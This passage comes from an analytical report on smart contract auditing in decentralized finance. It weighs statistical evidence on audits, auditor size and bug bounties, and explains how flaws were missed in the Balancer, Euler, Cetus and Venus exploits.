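The matched comparison is therefore the study's best evidence on whether having any audit helps. Its 95% interval runs from 18% lower odds of a hack for audited projects to 62% higher odds. If the matching removed all selection bias, the data are compatible with a small benefit, but not with one near the fourfold difference that Zhou and colleagues reported.

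If the audited projects were still inherently riskier than their partners after matching, this result could hide a larger benefit from audits. For audits to have halved the odds of a hack, the audited projects would need to have started with about 2.3 times the odds of their matched partners. For audits to have cut the odds to a quarter, they would need to have started with about five times the odds. A ratio of 2.3 is conceivable, given how much riskier lending protocols are than other projects, but a ratio of five is hard to believe between projects matched on size, sector and blockchain.

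The study may also understate how useful audits are for finding flaws in code. It counts hacks of every kind, including key thefts that no code review could prevent, and it counts a project as audited even if the auditors saw only part of the code.

In the dataset that Gattermayer and colleagues compiled for early 2026, only 20 of the 66 hacks of audited projects that they could classify exploited something within an audit's scope. Suppose audits had prevented 14 other in-scope attacks. Without audits there would have been 80 hacks instead of 66, so audits would have reduced the total by about 18%, the most that the matched comparison allows. But they would have stopped 14 of 34 attacks on the code they covered, or about two in five.

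This calculation combines two datasets from different years, so it is only an illustration. Still, auditors could be catching a substantial share of the dangerous flaws in the code they read without lowering their clients' overall hack rate much. That rate is useful to a client who wants to know the chance of being robbed, but it is a poor measure of how well auditors review code.

### Do the biggest auditors do better?

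According to the study's abstract, audits by "top-tier" firms are associated with fewer hacks. A firm counts as top-tier if it had one of the three largest market shares among newly launched protocols over the previous six months. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken were the top three at first, and Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist entered later. Trail of Bits is not on the list, so its clients would count as having hired a bottom-tier auditor. A firm that accepts few clients and spends longer on each would rank low, no matter how good its work was.

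The audit market is concentrated. *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance* (2023), which summarizes another study of DeFi audits, reports that the three largest auditors performed 46% of the engagements in that study's sample.

Before any correction for selection, clients of top-tier firms had 45% higher odds of being hacked than unaudited projects. Landsman and colleagues then looked only at audited projects and used a standard method, the Heckman correction, to account for the fact that these projects are not a random sample. They found no detectable difference in hacks between clients of top-tier firms and the rest. The correction accounts for which projects buy an audit, but not for which of them choose a top-tier firm. If the riskiest projects tend to choose top-tier firms, that could hide a real benefit from using those firms.

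The favourable result comes from a second instrument, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers argue that AI tools made it cheaper for a project to check its own code, especially if it had its own developers, reducing the need for an expensive auditor. They treated a public code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a sign that a project had in-house developers. After the release, projects with a repository became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier firm. Using the hacks that followed, they estimated the effect of a top-tier audit as −1.710.

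That number comes from a probit model, which converts a project's traits into a score and the score into a probability. It is a change in the score, not a fall of 171 percentage points in the probability of a hack. For a project with a 4% chance of being hacked, a drop of 1.71 in the score reduces the chance to about 0.03%, or roughly 1 in 3,700.

The model's estimate is too large to take at face value. If thieves hacked 4% of top-tier clients, about the average for the whole sample, the model implies that almost half of all top-tier clients would have been hacked without a top-tier audit. Projects with no audit are hacked far less often than that.

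The instrument is valid only if ChatGPT changed these projects' risk of a hack solely by changing which auditors they hired. That is doubtful, because the argument for the instrument is that ChatGPT helped developers find their own flaws, which could itself lower the risk. In the researchers' test, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, detected 84% of the known flaws in a set of contracts. They also found that DeFi developers submitted less code on days when ChatGPT was down.

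If AI tools directly made these projects safer, the method would understate the benefit of top-tier audits. But ChatGPT may also have helped thieves read public code, or encouraged developers to release faulty code sooner. Either would have caused more hacks among projects with public repositories, and the method would wrongly attribute those hacks to the lack of a top-tier auditor.

Even a small side effect of this kind would greatly distort the estimate. A simple linear version of the calculation would divide the change in hacks by the 17-point change in hiring, which multiplies any error by about six. One extra hack per 100 projects, caused by something other than the choice of auditor, would appear as a benefit of about 6 percentage points from top-tier audits, which is more than the entire 4% hack rate.

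Landsman and colleagues recognise that having a public repository is a strategic choice, so they repeated the test with another instrument, the mix of blockchains on which a project launched. Their theory is that blockchains with more community governance offer more informal review, which reduces the need for a large auditor. The result was similar, but the sample had only 192 projects, of which about eight would have been hacked at the average rate. Blockchains also differ in many other ways that could affect security.

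The draft describes the reduction in losses under the ChatGPT instrument as significant, but the estimate is −5.488 with a standard error of 5.145, which is compatible with no effect. The versions that use a shorter period around ChatGPT's release or the mix of blockchains do give significant reductions in losses, but the same doubts about the instruments apply. In another version of the abstract, *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024) calls the evidence "descriptive", which is fairer. It is still unknown whether large firms prevent more hacks than small ones.

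### Bug bounties

The results for bug bounties have similar problems. In a simple comparison across almost 100,000 project-months, hacks were 0.4 percentage points less likely when a project had a bounty programme. In a comparison of each project with itself over time, the difference was 1.7 points.

A project's age could explain much of this. Most hacks happen within six months of launch, so a project that starts a bounty in its second year has already survived the most dangerous period. Projects also start bounties because of hacks. Landsman and colleagues report that a project's chance of having a programme is about 10% before a hack and rises by 15 to 20 percentage points in the six months after it. The bounty then looks effective because the hack came before it and the months that follow are quieter.

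An estimate that again used the ChatGPT instrument to deal with such problems found that a bounty lowers the probability of a hack by 28 percentage points. Because the model is linear, this is an absolute reduction. An average project can't gain that much, because its risk was only about 4% to begin with.

The two analyses also make contradictory assumptions because they use the same instrument. The top-tier analysis assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks only through the choice of auditor, while the bounty analysis assumes that it affected them only through bounties. If ChatGPT changed both, as the researchers report, neither assumption holds. Bounties may well prevent hacks, but these estimates don't show how much they help.

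### What a client's hack costs the auditor

A strong penalty for failure could make auditors careful even without reliable statistics on who does the best work. Landsman and colleagues found that, among the six large firms, an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a client's hack, roughly a fifth of the group's average share of 20%. They found no significant loss after six or twelve months.

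The six-month figure suggests a recovery, since it is consistent with a remaining loss of at most about 1 point. The twelve-month figure is less precise and is consistent with a loss of up to 5 points. Even these margins are uncertain because the data cover only six firms.

If an auditor's income follows its market share and the drop in share lasts one quarter, a client's hack costs the auditor about 5% of a year's audit income. The average hack in the study cost more than $20 million, mostly from users' deposits. The size of the theft made little difference to the auditor, since a theft twice as large was associated with a further drop in market share of at most 0.2 points.

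The 2021 hack of Poly Network, a bridge that lost more than $600 million, suggests that an auditor's public response to a hack affects how much market share it loses. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited the bridge before launch. CertiK published a detailed technical account within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% before recovering. Hacken said little in public, and its share fell from between 15% and 20% to below 5% and stayed there. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how the firms handled the crisis, though one case can't prove this.

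Hacks also bring business to large audit firms as a group. After a hack, projects that had used a smaller auditor had about 3.6 times the odds of moving to a top-tier firm, and unaudited victims were also more likely to hire one. The largest firms together therefore lose little when audits fail, although each firm still has a reason to avoid being linked to a hack.

Payment terms do little to strengthen these incentives. The project chooses its auditor and normally pays a fixed fee, whatever the review finds. An audit report also has commercial value, since earlier research cited by Landsman and colleagues found that token prices rise when projects announce audits and that audited projects attract more deposits. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest, but they need a licence and work under enforced standards and liability rules. Smart contract auditors need no licence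 and have no generally accepted standard.

This doesn't prove that auditors go easy on their clients, but it does mean that an auditor who spends an extra week looking for a hard-to-find flaw pays for that week, while most of the benefit goes to depositors, who neither choose the auditor nor pay the fee. The market's penalty is also poorly targeted. Landsman and colleagues measured it after any hack of a client, whether the auditor had missed the flaw, reported it and been ignored, or never seen the code that failed.

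## When an audited project was hacked, had the auditors seen the flaw?

Judging by the published cases, the auditors usually had not seen the flaw. They had named the exploited flaw in only 7 of 43 audited projects attacked between 2018 and 2022. The other 36 raise the harder question of how many flaws a review misses, including those no attacker has found.

### Forty-three audited victims

Feng and colleagues sorted the victims that had bought an audit before the attack by how the auditors had dealt with the exploited flaw.

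| What the auditors had done | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the exploited flaw | 7 | 16% |
| Looked for that kind of flaw without finding it | 11 | 26% |
| Not mentioned the flaw | 25 | 58% |

Of the seven named flaws, the projects left three unfixed and repaired one only in part. These four are clear unfixed findings, about 9% of the 43 cases. The status of a fifth was unclear. The projects had fixed the other two, but thieves exploited them anyway. The repair may have failed, the developers may never have deployed it, or the thief may have used another flaw of the same kind. The paper doesn't establish which. Feng and colleagues conclude that project owners lacked urgency, which may be true of the three that did nothing but hardly fits the two that made a repair.

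The 11 cases in the middle row look most like in-scope misses. Five involved a missing check or missing logic, and three involved calls to an untrusted contract. The other three were a reentrancy flaw, a manipulated oracle and a counterfeit token. But "missing checks or logic" is so broad that almost any auditor could claim to have looked for it. Feng and colleagues also don't report comparing the audited code with the attacked code, so some of these flaws may have been introduced after the audit.

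It is unclear whether the 25 unmentioned flaws were in the code the auditors read, so auditors in this sample could have missed as many as 36 flaws in that code, or fewer than 11.

The paper's totals also don't add up. Feng and colleagues count 189 exploited vulnerabilities but assign 140 to unaudited projects and 43 to audited ones, which leaves six unaccounted for. Their list of attacks has only 181 entries, but one attack can exploit several vulnerabilities, so that difference doesn't explain the missing six. The three groups of audited vulnerabilities do add up to 43, and the paper's lists of the audit firms involved match the groups of 11 and 25, so the error is probably outside the audited cases.

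CertiK appears on those lists in 13 of the 36 cases where the auditors had not reported the flaw. It was also one of the largest audit firms, so this count is not evidence of poor work.

Feng and colleagues found that stolen keys, backdoors, insider theft and similar causes made up a smaller share of the flaws in audited projects than in unaudited ones, and they take this as confirmation that audits curb such problems. But selection could produce the same pattern, because a founder who plans to steal the deposits through a backdoor has good reason not to hire an auditor.

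### Warnings that projects left alone

Venus Protocol, a lending service on BNB Chain, left a flaw in place after an audit reported it. Venus capped the amount of each token it would accept as collateral. The cap applied to ordinary deposits but not to tokens sent directly to the contract, which Venus called donations. According to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026), posted on Venus's forum, a 2023 audit on the contest platform Code4rena had identified this gap. Venus did not close it, on the grounds that donations had "no negative side effects". The Block's *Venus Protocol left with roughly $2M in bad debt after exploit* adds that the team had disputed the finding, arguing that the contracts were meant to support donations.

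On 15 March 2026 an attacker used the gap to build up collateral in THE, the token of the exchange Thena, to 3.67 times the cap. The attacker drove up the token's price and borrowed about $14.9 million against it. When the price collapsed, forced sales of the collateral recovered most of the money but left Venus with about $2.15 million in debt that the collateral no longer covered.

Venus had other warnings besides the audit. In February 2025, an attack by nearly the same method cost its branch on another blockchain, ZKSync, more than $700,000, according to The Block. The 2026 attacker then spent nine months accumulating the token THE, reaching 84% of the cap. Halborn (2026) reports that users had flagged the attacker's address and that Venus declined to act, citing decentralization.

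The auditors' warning covered only part of the attack, which also needed a thinly traded token, a price that one buyer could move, and a single holder with most of the supply. A reviewer can notice a gap in a safety limit without working out how anyone could profit from it, and the client can then dismiss it as harmless. The post-mortem recommends treating any way around a safety limit as a possible attack, even if nobody can yet describe one. It also found no net gain for the attacker on the blockchain, though the attacker may have profited from bets on the token elsewhere. A reviewer who considered only whether a thief could profit from donations might therefore have wrongly dismissed the gap, as Venus did.

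Pragma says it had warned Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, that the price feed Pragma supplied to it was high-risk, according to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026). On 17 September 2026 Nostra disclosed that someone had borrowed about $3.5 million against Nostra's own token, NSTR, at a false price. One independent researcher put that price at roughly 8,306 times the real one. The false price came through Pragma's service, so Pragma has an interest in saying it gave a warning. Nostra had not published a post-mortem when Rekt's article appeared six days after the disclosure.

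Nostra also had some warning from its own experience. In March 2025 it paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and admitted it had no fallback source of prices. It is unknown whether its auditors had raised the problem. Exponential's *Nostra*, a risk rating from before the theft, lists audits by Trail of Bits and Zellic as not yet public. The theft therefore can't count as a case of an unfixed audit finding, though Nostra may have disregarded a warning.

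Depositors could in principle check for unfixed flaws themselves, because audit reports usually record whether the client resolved each problem, partly resolved it or only acknowledged it. But some of the DeFi users Feng and colleagues interviewed found the technical findings hard to understand, so publishing a flaw may inform thieves more than depositors.

### What automated tools caught

Most of the 43 victims had received no such warning from their auditors, so the larger question is what reviewers miss. One way to measure this is to test a reviewer on code that attackers have already exploited. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) did this in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, using five automated tools that predate AI reviewers. They started from the same 181 attacks and kept the 127 that exploited flaws in a contract or in a protocol's design. Those 127 attacks had cost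 $2.3 billion.

The tools were Slither, a static analyser; ConFuzzius, a fuzzer; Solhint, which looks for bad coding patterns; and Mythril and Oyente, which explore the possible paths through a program by treating its inputs as unknowns. Each tool could run for up to an hour on each contract.

At least one tool was designed to look for the type of flaw behind 32 of the 127 attacks. Together, the tools found the exploited flaw in 11 attacks (8% of the total), which accounted for about $150 million in losses. All 11 flaws were reentrancy flaws, the type behind The DAO theft, and Slither found all of them. The tools could not detect the two most common causes, missing logic or checks (42 attacks) and manipulated price sources (29).

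Slither did best on reentrancy, but even there only 11 of its 80 warnings, about one in seven, pointed to a flaw used in an attack. Some of the other 69 may have pointed to real flaws that no thief had used, but Chaliasos and colleagues did not check them individually.

The 8% figure probably understates how useful the tools were. Many developers run a free tool like Slither before launch and fix the flaws it finds, so those flaws never lead to a theft. The flaws in the hacked contracts are a sample of those that remained after any checks the developers made.

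Chaliasos and colleagues also estimate that tools that require someone to first specify how the contract should behave could have prevented another 47 attacks. The researchers did not run these tools. They counted every attack in their categories for missing logic, missing checks and logic errors, so 47 is an upper bound that assumes someone would have specified the right property every time.

Trail of Bits' count of 246 audit findings shows a similar gap between what tools could detect and what they have detected. The firm judged that static tools could in future detect 26% of the findings, and that dynamic tools, which execute the code, could detect 37%, though usually only if someone added a property to check. Chaliasos and colleagues note that the auditors used tools in 21 of the 23 audits but explicitly credited them with only 4 of the 246 findings. Trail of Bits also judged that 35%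 of the high-severity findings would probably remain undetectable by automated tools.

The developers' own tests were no substitute for an audit, in which auditors look for failures the developers didn't imagine. Trail of Bits found no significant link between the quality of a project's unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time, and the number of flaws its auditors found. If anything, better-tested projects had slightly more flaws, perhaps because complex projects need more tests. With only 23 audits, the analysis could have missed a modest benefit. The academic version of the work, Groce, Feist and colleagues' *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), concludes that good unit tests alone don't protect a contract against serious flaws.

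### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

The recall of human reviewers is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project. To estimate how many flaws remain, two people can review the same code separately and compare their findings. There are probably many more flaws if their lists hardly overlap, but few may be left if the lists are mostly the same.

Biologists use this reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark n₁ fish, release them, and later make a second catch of n₂ fish, of which m carry a mark. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, the marked share of the second catch (m/n₂) should be close to the marked share of the whole population (n₁/N). Rearranging gives the population:

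N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Software engineers have applied the same formula to code inspections, with two reviewers in place of the two catches. Suppose Alice finds 10 flaws in a contract and Bob finds 8, and 4 of the flaws are on both lists. Alice found 4 of Bob's 8, which suggests that she finds about half of the flaws, so the contract has about 20. Together they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain that neither has seen.

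The estimate is reliable only if Alice's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether Bob found it. In practice, some flaws are easier to see than others, and reviewers who have trained on the same examples, run the same tools and used similar checklists tend to find the same ones. That raises m and lowers the estimate. Suppose the contract really has 40 flaws, 20 of a familiar kind and 20 of a kind that neither reviewer thinks to look for. Alice finds 10 of the familiar flaws, Bob finds 8, and they share 4, as before. The formula still gives 20 because it can't account for flaws that both reviewers are certain to miss, so 26 flaws remain unseen instead of the 6 it implies.

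More generally, let a and b be the average chances that Alice and Bob find a flaw, and let c be the covariance of those chances across the flaws. The covariance is positive when flaws that are easy for Alice to find also tend to be easy for Bob. The expected number of shared findings is then N(ab + c), and the formula gives an estimate of roughly N × ab / (ab + c), which is less than N whenever c is positive. In the example with 40 flaws, a is 0.25, b is 0.2 and c is 0.05, so the estimate is half the true number.

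Chaliasos and colleagues tested tools on flaws that thieves had already exploited, so the formula's estimate can be checked against a known total. Slither found 11 of these flaws and Mythril found 1, which Slither had also found. The formula gives 11 × 1 / 1 = 11, which suggests that the tools missed nothing. In fact there were 127 attacks, 13 of them through reentrancy. The estimate is very imprecise because it depends on a single shared finding, but the main problem is that both tools found only reentrancy flaws among these.

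The formula can also give too high a total. This happens if Alice concentrates on the arithmetic and Bob on who has permission to do what, because they will share few findings however thorough they are. False alarms have a similar effect, because they lengthen the two lists without necessarily adding to the overlap.

The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. In the invented example, 4 shared findings give an estimate of 20, but 3 would give about 27 and 5 would give 16. Most projects have few critical flaws, so two reviewers may well have only one such finding in common, or none, in which case the formula gives no answer. Including minor findings would make the estimate steadier, but it would then mostly reflect how well reviewers notice minor problems.

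This calculation works poorly on successive audits of one project. The client normally fixes the flaws the first firm reported before the second firm starts, so the second can't find them again. These repairs reduce the overlap between the two audits' findings, and the formula would then greatly overstate how many flaws remain.

Audit contests suit the method better because many people review the same version at the same time. Code4rena's *BendDAO Invitational* (2024) had five reviewers over four weeks, which gives ten pairs to compare. In Code4rena's *Venus Prime* (2023), held after the contest that identified the gap in Venus's caps, 130 people submitted reports on a week's work, which gives 8,385 pairs. Comparing many pairs would show which flaws nearly everyone finds and which only one person finds. Many flaws with only one finder would suggest that the whole group had missed others.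 Even 130 reviewers can all miss the same flaw, though, so it would still be safer to treat the total as a minimum.

### Flawed contracts that nobody robbed

A project that has gone years without a theft may still need such estimates, because its code could have flaws that nobody has exploited. Perez and Livshits found that attackers had exploited under 2% of the contracts that tools had flagged. The 463 exploited contracts involved about $1.7 million, according to figures that Chaliasos and colleagues cite, or less than $4,000 each on average.

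False alarms probably explain part of the low rate, and many of the contracts may also have held too little money to be worth attacking. If real flaws lead to theft anywhere near this rarely, the fact that a contract hasn't been robbed is very weak evidence that it is safe. For illustration, if half of all contracts had a serious flaw and thieves exploited 2% of those, learning that a particular contract had never been robbed would lower the chance that it is flawed from 50% to 49.5%.

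A clean record is stronger evidence of security when a contract holds a lot of money, because more people have a reason to attack it. Chaliasos and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that most of the tools' other warnings must have been false or unexploitable, since the contracts held millions of dollars and would have attracted attackers. But money and publicity don't guarantee that thieves will find a flaw quickly. The gap in Venus's caps was a known weakness of lending protocols built on the same design, yet the attack on the THE market came almost three years after the audit that identified it.

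## Why do careful reviewers miss flaws in code they have read?

Euler, Cetus and Balancer had each paid for several audits, but together they lost more than $500 million to errors in one or two lines of code. In each case, specialists had examined the faulty code, closely related code, or code that depended on it. The projects and several of their auditors have since explained what went wrong. Most of them are describing their own work, so their accounts are better evidence of how the code failed than of who was to blame.

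### An error of less than one unit

Balancer runs exchange pools. Each pool holds two or more tokens, and a formula sets the rate at which users can swap one for another. Depositors receive pool tokens, which work like shares in the pool's holdings. A swap should never reduce the value of those shares.

Contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round any fractions. The usual rule is to round in the protocol's favour. Balancer v2 broke this rule in one place, according to *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) by Certora, a formal verification firm that had worked for Balancer for four years. When a user asked for a fixed amount of a token, the pool rounded that amount down before working out the price, so it charged for slightly less than it paid out.

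Balancer's programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a comment beside the line that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". One version of the comment added that there was no error at all unless someone replaced the function that supplied the conversion factors. The early pools did have no error, because their factors only adjusted for the number of decimal places in each token, and multiplying a whole number by 1,000 leaves no fraction to drop. Later pool types also multiplied by an exchange rate, such as 1.058, which usually leaves a fraction.

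Rounding away a fraction of a unit could matter when the amount is small. A currency booth that sold crowns at $1.05 each and dropped the cents from every total would charge $1,050,010 for 1,000,010 crowns instead of $1,050,010.50, losing 50 cents on a sale of over a million dollars. It would charge $19 for 19 crowns instead of $19.95, losing almost 5% of the price.

Repetition increases the loss. A thousand purchases of 19 crowns cost the booth $950, while a single purchase of 19,000 crowns costs it nothing because the price is exactly $19,950. Even repeated losses look harmless on Ethereum, because the smallest unit of ether is a quintillionth of a coin. A thief who collected a billion such units would have far less than a cent and would pay more than that in transaction fees.

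The rounding errors were dangerous because the pool then priced its shares by what it held. Suppose the booth has shareholders and prices its shares by what is in the till. If the till holds only $20, a loss of 95 cents lowers the share price by nearly 5%, and 14 successive losses of that proportion cut it in half. Someone who owes the booth a million shares could then buy them at half price and settle the debt. Each rounding error is at most a dollar, but the shareholders' loss grows with the number of shares bought at the reduced price.

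Balancer's pools had a similar weakness. Their balances could fall very low during a transaction, which made rounding errors proportionally large, and the price of pool tokens depended on those balances. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) traces the distorted price to two paired conversions that rounded inconsistently. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenZeppelin, one of Balancer's auditors, put the losses from the theft on 3 November 2025 at more than $120 million across Balancer and projects that had copied its code.

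### What Balancer's auditors had reported

Auditors had warned Balancer about rounding more than once. OpenZeppelin had reported in a review of an earlier set of Balancer's pool contracts that rounding errors did not always favour the pool, and rated the problem low severity. The table lists the published reviews of v2 that came closest to the flaw.

| Date | Reviewer | What it examined | Result on rounding |
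|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Early stable and weighted pools, and the vault that holds the funds | The rounding line was present but harmless in these pools |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | First review of v2 | Found similar errors and wrote an appendix on rounding |
| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pools and their mathematics | The pool types at risk were outside the scope |
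| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools | Reported the flaw with "undetermined severity" |
| 2022 | Certora | Stable pools | Proved other properties and missed the flaw |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable stable pools, the type later robbed | The scope excluded the mathematical library |

The October 2021 review came closest. Trail of Bits now says the thieves exploited the same vulnerability it reported then, though in a different type of pool. At the time, the firm could not tell whether anyone could profit from the rounding in the linear pools as Balancer had configured them. It recommended thorough fuzz testing to confirm that every arithmetic operation rounded in the intended direction. In its account of the theft, the firm doesn't say whether Balancer followed this advice.

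The firm had therefore seen the error but could not judge its importance. Trail of Bits explains that a loss of one unit may seem insignificant when a fuzzer first finds it, and may become profitable to an attacker only in a nearly empty pool with particular settings. To grade the finding correctly, a reviewer would have had to look for that combination of conditions. A grade of "undetermined" also gives the client little guidance about whether the error is dangerous.

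Trail of Bits' 2022 review left out the library containing the pools' formula, but that doesn't fully explain why the firm missed the flaw. Certora, like Brener and colleagues, locates the faulty rounding in a scaling function, which converts the amounts before the formula uses them. Trail of Bits doesn't say whether its review covered that function.

OpenZeppelin had read the faulty line in early 2021, along with the programmers' comment about when it would become unsafe. That condition did not hold in the pools it was reviewing. Brener and colleagues date the first pool type that met the condition to 16 July 2021, five weeks before OpenZeppelin's second audit began. The linear pools followed on 1 September, during that audit, and the pool type that was later robbed followed on 20 September, ten days after the audit ended. None of these three pool types was in the second audit's scope.

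Four firms reviewed Balancer v2, each with a different scope. The vulnerability came from how an old line of code interacted with a new kind of pool, so a reviewer had to consider both to see it. The case is partly a missed flaw, partly a warning that nobody resolved and partly a later change, so it doesn't fit entirely into any one of the four categories of theft after an audit.

### Proofs that left room for the loss

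Certora's 2022 review used both formal verification and manual reading. Unlike a fuzzer, which tries a large sample of inputs, a formal prover checks every possible input to its model of the contract. A successful proof is the strongest assurance in the field, but it covers only the properties that someone has written down.

Certora proved two properties of Balancer's pools. Let *S* be the total number of pool tokens, *A* the pool's assets, and *b*₁, *b*₂, … the holdings of each user.

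- *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *S*. Users together never hold more pool tokens than exist.
- *S* can increase only if *A* increases too. Nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets.

Both properties can hold while a pool loses money. Suppose Alice has 60 pool tokens and Bob has 40, and the pool holds $1,000. A series of underpriced swaps then drains $500. Alice and Bob still hold 100 tokens between them, and nobody has created new ones, so neither property has failed. But each token is now worth $5 instead of $10.

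After the theft, Certora identified two further properties that would have caught this type of flaw. The first is that no user action may lower *A*/*S*, the value behind each pool token. The second is that swapping one token for another and back must never leave the user with more than they started with. Neither is hard to state, and Certora says it routinely proves properties of this kind for other protocols.

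Certora's account doesn't explain why specialists chose the weaker pair, but the pair does rule out an obvious disaster, in which someone creates shares from nothing and cashes them in. Whoever writes the properties has to imagine the failure first, just as an auditor does when reading code. When Chaliasos and colleagues estimated how many attacks such tools could have prevented, they assumed that someone would always specify the right property, but the specialists who wrote Balancer's properties didn't specify the right one.

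Certora's model of the pools was also a weakness. It used simplified versions of the pools' mathematical functions to make the proofs manageable, and Certora now warns that this can hide small rounding errors that build up. Even a proof of the right property might have missed the flaw if the model used exact arithmetic where the real contract rounded.

Better properties don't remove this difficulty. For Balancer v3, Certora did check that a swap followed by its reverse could not produce a gain, but the full system was too complex for the prover, so the firm proved the rule on simplified pools and added ordinary tests for the rest. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't exclude every possible exploit.

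### The donation function

Euler, a lending protocol, had to ensure that a user's collateral still covered their debt after every action. The functions that moved a user's assets ended with a check for this, except donateToReserves. In March 2023 an attacker used that function to take about $197 million, which the attacker later returned.

Developers added the function because of an earlier flaw that all of Euler's previous auditors had overlooked, according to a co-founder's account of the theft published by Euler Labs, the company that built the protocol. The flaw was small but could let someone steal the first deposit in a new market. An outside researcher reported it through the bug bounty almost a year before the theft. The repair worked for new markets but not for some existing ones, so the developers also let users donate part of their own deposits to the protocol's reserves. The repair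 went live by July 2022.

After the theft, people on social media claimed that this function had never been audited. The co-founder calls it "most definitely audited" and says that the developers sent the whole fix to Sherlock, their most recent auditor and the protocol's insurer. Sherlock's response supports this account. According to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023), Sherlock agreed to the $4.5 million payment the day after the theft and described it as compensation for "a missed vulnerability".

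Most of Euler's auditors had a good answer to the same accusation, because they had not reviewed the function. Omniscia told The Block that it had reviewed only Euler's connection to Chainlink, an oracle service. Hacken counts six firms that had audited Euler and notes that not all of them had reviewed this function, which didn't exist when auditors examined the original code in 2021. Sherlock, however, missed the flaw even though the function was within the scope of its review.

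Sherlock also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because it had insured the code it reviewed. Euler Labs puts the possible payout at $10 million, while The Block reports cover of up to $7 million, subject to a limit that reduced the claim. Sherlock still missed the flaw, which suggests that a financial stake can't make up for a gap in what reviewers think to check. But the payment was only about 2% of what the attacker took, so the case doesn't show what effect a larger liability would have.

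The donation function is easy to overlook because it seems harmless. It gives a user's money to the protocol at the user's request. The co-founder says that no ordinary user would want to donate so much that their loan became unsafe, so it's "not hard to see how it was missed". The tests reflected the same assumption. Hacken found that the developers had not tested a donation by a user who already had a loan, or checked the state of the donor's loan afterward.

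The missing check became expensive because of two other rules. Jon Stephens, chief executive of the security firm Veridise, explains that Euler let users borrow up to 95% of the value of their deposits and offered a discount to anyone who took over an unhealthy loan. The discount grew as the loan got worse, up to 20%. Such a discount gives outsiders a reason to clear up unhealthy loans quickly. It works as long as borrowers can't benefit from making a loan unhealthy on purpose, but the donation function made that possible.

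A reviewer reading the function by itself could notice the missing check, but couldn't tell whether it mattered without also reading the borrowing and liquidation rules. Stephens points out that an audit of an upgrade often covers only the changed code, so reviewers can do the audit properly and never read the old code that makes the change dangerous.

### More combinations than anyone can read

Flaws like Euler's are hard to find partly because the number of possible combinations of functions grows much faster than the amount of code. A protocol with 50 public functions has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. Adding one function creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new groups of three. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each new group of three would need about 25 working days, without considering the order of the calls or the amounts involved.

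No reviewer checks every combination of functions. Reviewers skip the ones they judge to be safe, and a donation looks safe. Stephens recommends a more mechanical approach. The reviewer first writes down what must always be true, then lists every function that can change a user's balance, however safe it looks, and confirms that each one keeps those conditions true. This leaves perhaps a dozen functions to check instead of thousands of combinations, but it covers only the conditions the reviewer wrote down.

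Flaws can also arise from how several protocols work together. In 2022 a researcher showed Sherlock a flaw in how its contracts worked with those of Euler and 1inch, a trading service, and Sherlock paid $250,000 for the report. Exploiting the flaw would have required detailed knowledge of all three systems, more than six months and over $1 billion in flash loans. Trail of Bits had recently audited Sherlock's contract, and Sherlock and Certora had audited the Euler function involved. Those audits may have been sound for the parts they covered.

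Auditors acknowledge that their time is limited. ChainSecurity warns in its *Code Assessment of the Euler Vault Kit Smart Contracts* (2024), a review of Euler's next version, that audits are time-boxed and cannot uncover every vulnerability. It is harder to show that a lack of time caused a particular miss. Neither the auditors who have written about Balancer nor Euler's co-founder blames a short schedule. Extra weeks would have helped only if the reviewers had spent them on the combination that produced the flaw.

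### A safety check in a trusted library

Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost $223 million on 22 May 2025 because a check meant to prevent an arithmetic error compared a number with the wrong limit. Depositors should have had to put in as much as their share of the pool was worth, but when the check failed, a depositor could get an enormous share for almost nothing.

A pocket calculator with room for eight digits can illustrate the error. Multiplying by 1,000 moves every digit three places to the left, so 200,007 becomes 200,007,000, which has nine digits. If the calculator drops the first digit without warning, it shows 00,007,000, and a shop billing from the display would charge 7,000 for goods worth more than 200 million. To prevent this, the calculator should reject any number of 100,000 or more before multiplying by 1,000.

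Cetus's code did the same thing in binary. One step moved a number 64 places to the left in a space of 256 binary digits (bits), so the number could safely have at most 192. The contract's language, Move, stops a program when an addition or multiplication produces too large a result, but not when a shift does, so the developers wrote their own check. That check tested for a 256-bit limit instead of a 192-bit one, according to Cetus's explanation as reported in The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. In the calculator example, the equivalent mistake would be to refuse only numbers above 99,900,000.

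The check is another example of a repair that contained a flaw. According to Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025), the security firm OtterSec reviewed an earlier version of Cetus, written for the Aptos blockchain, in early 2023. OtterSec found that the code shifted a number without checking its size and recommended a checked version, which solved the problem. A couple of months later, the developers moved the code to Sui and introduced the faulty limit in the new version of the check.

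OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, then audited the Sui version without finding the error. Dedaub suggests that the mathematical library may have been outside the scope, or that the auditors may have worried less about large numbers because Sui, unlike Aptos at the time, handled 256-bit numbers without custom code. A simpler explanation may be that a reviewer who sees a function with "checked" in its name, where an earlier audit had asked for a check, has some reason not to examine it further.

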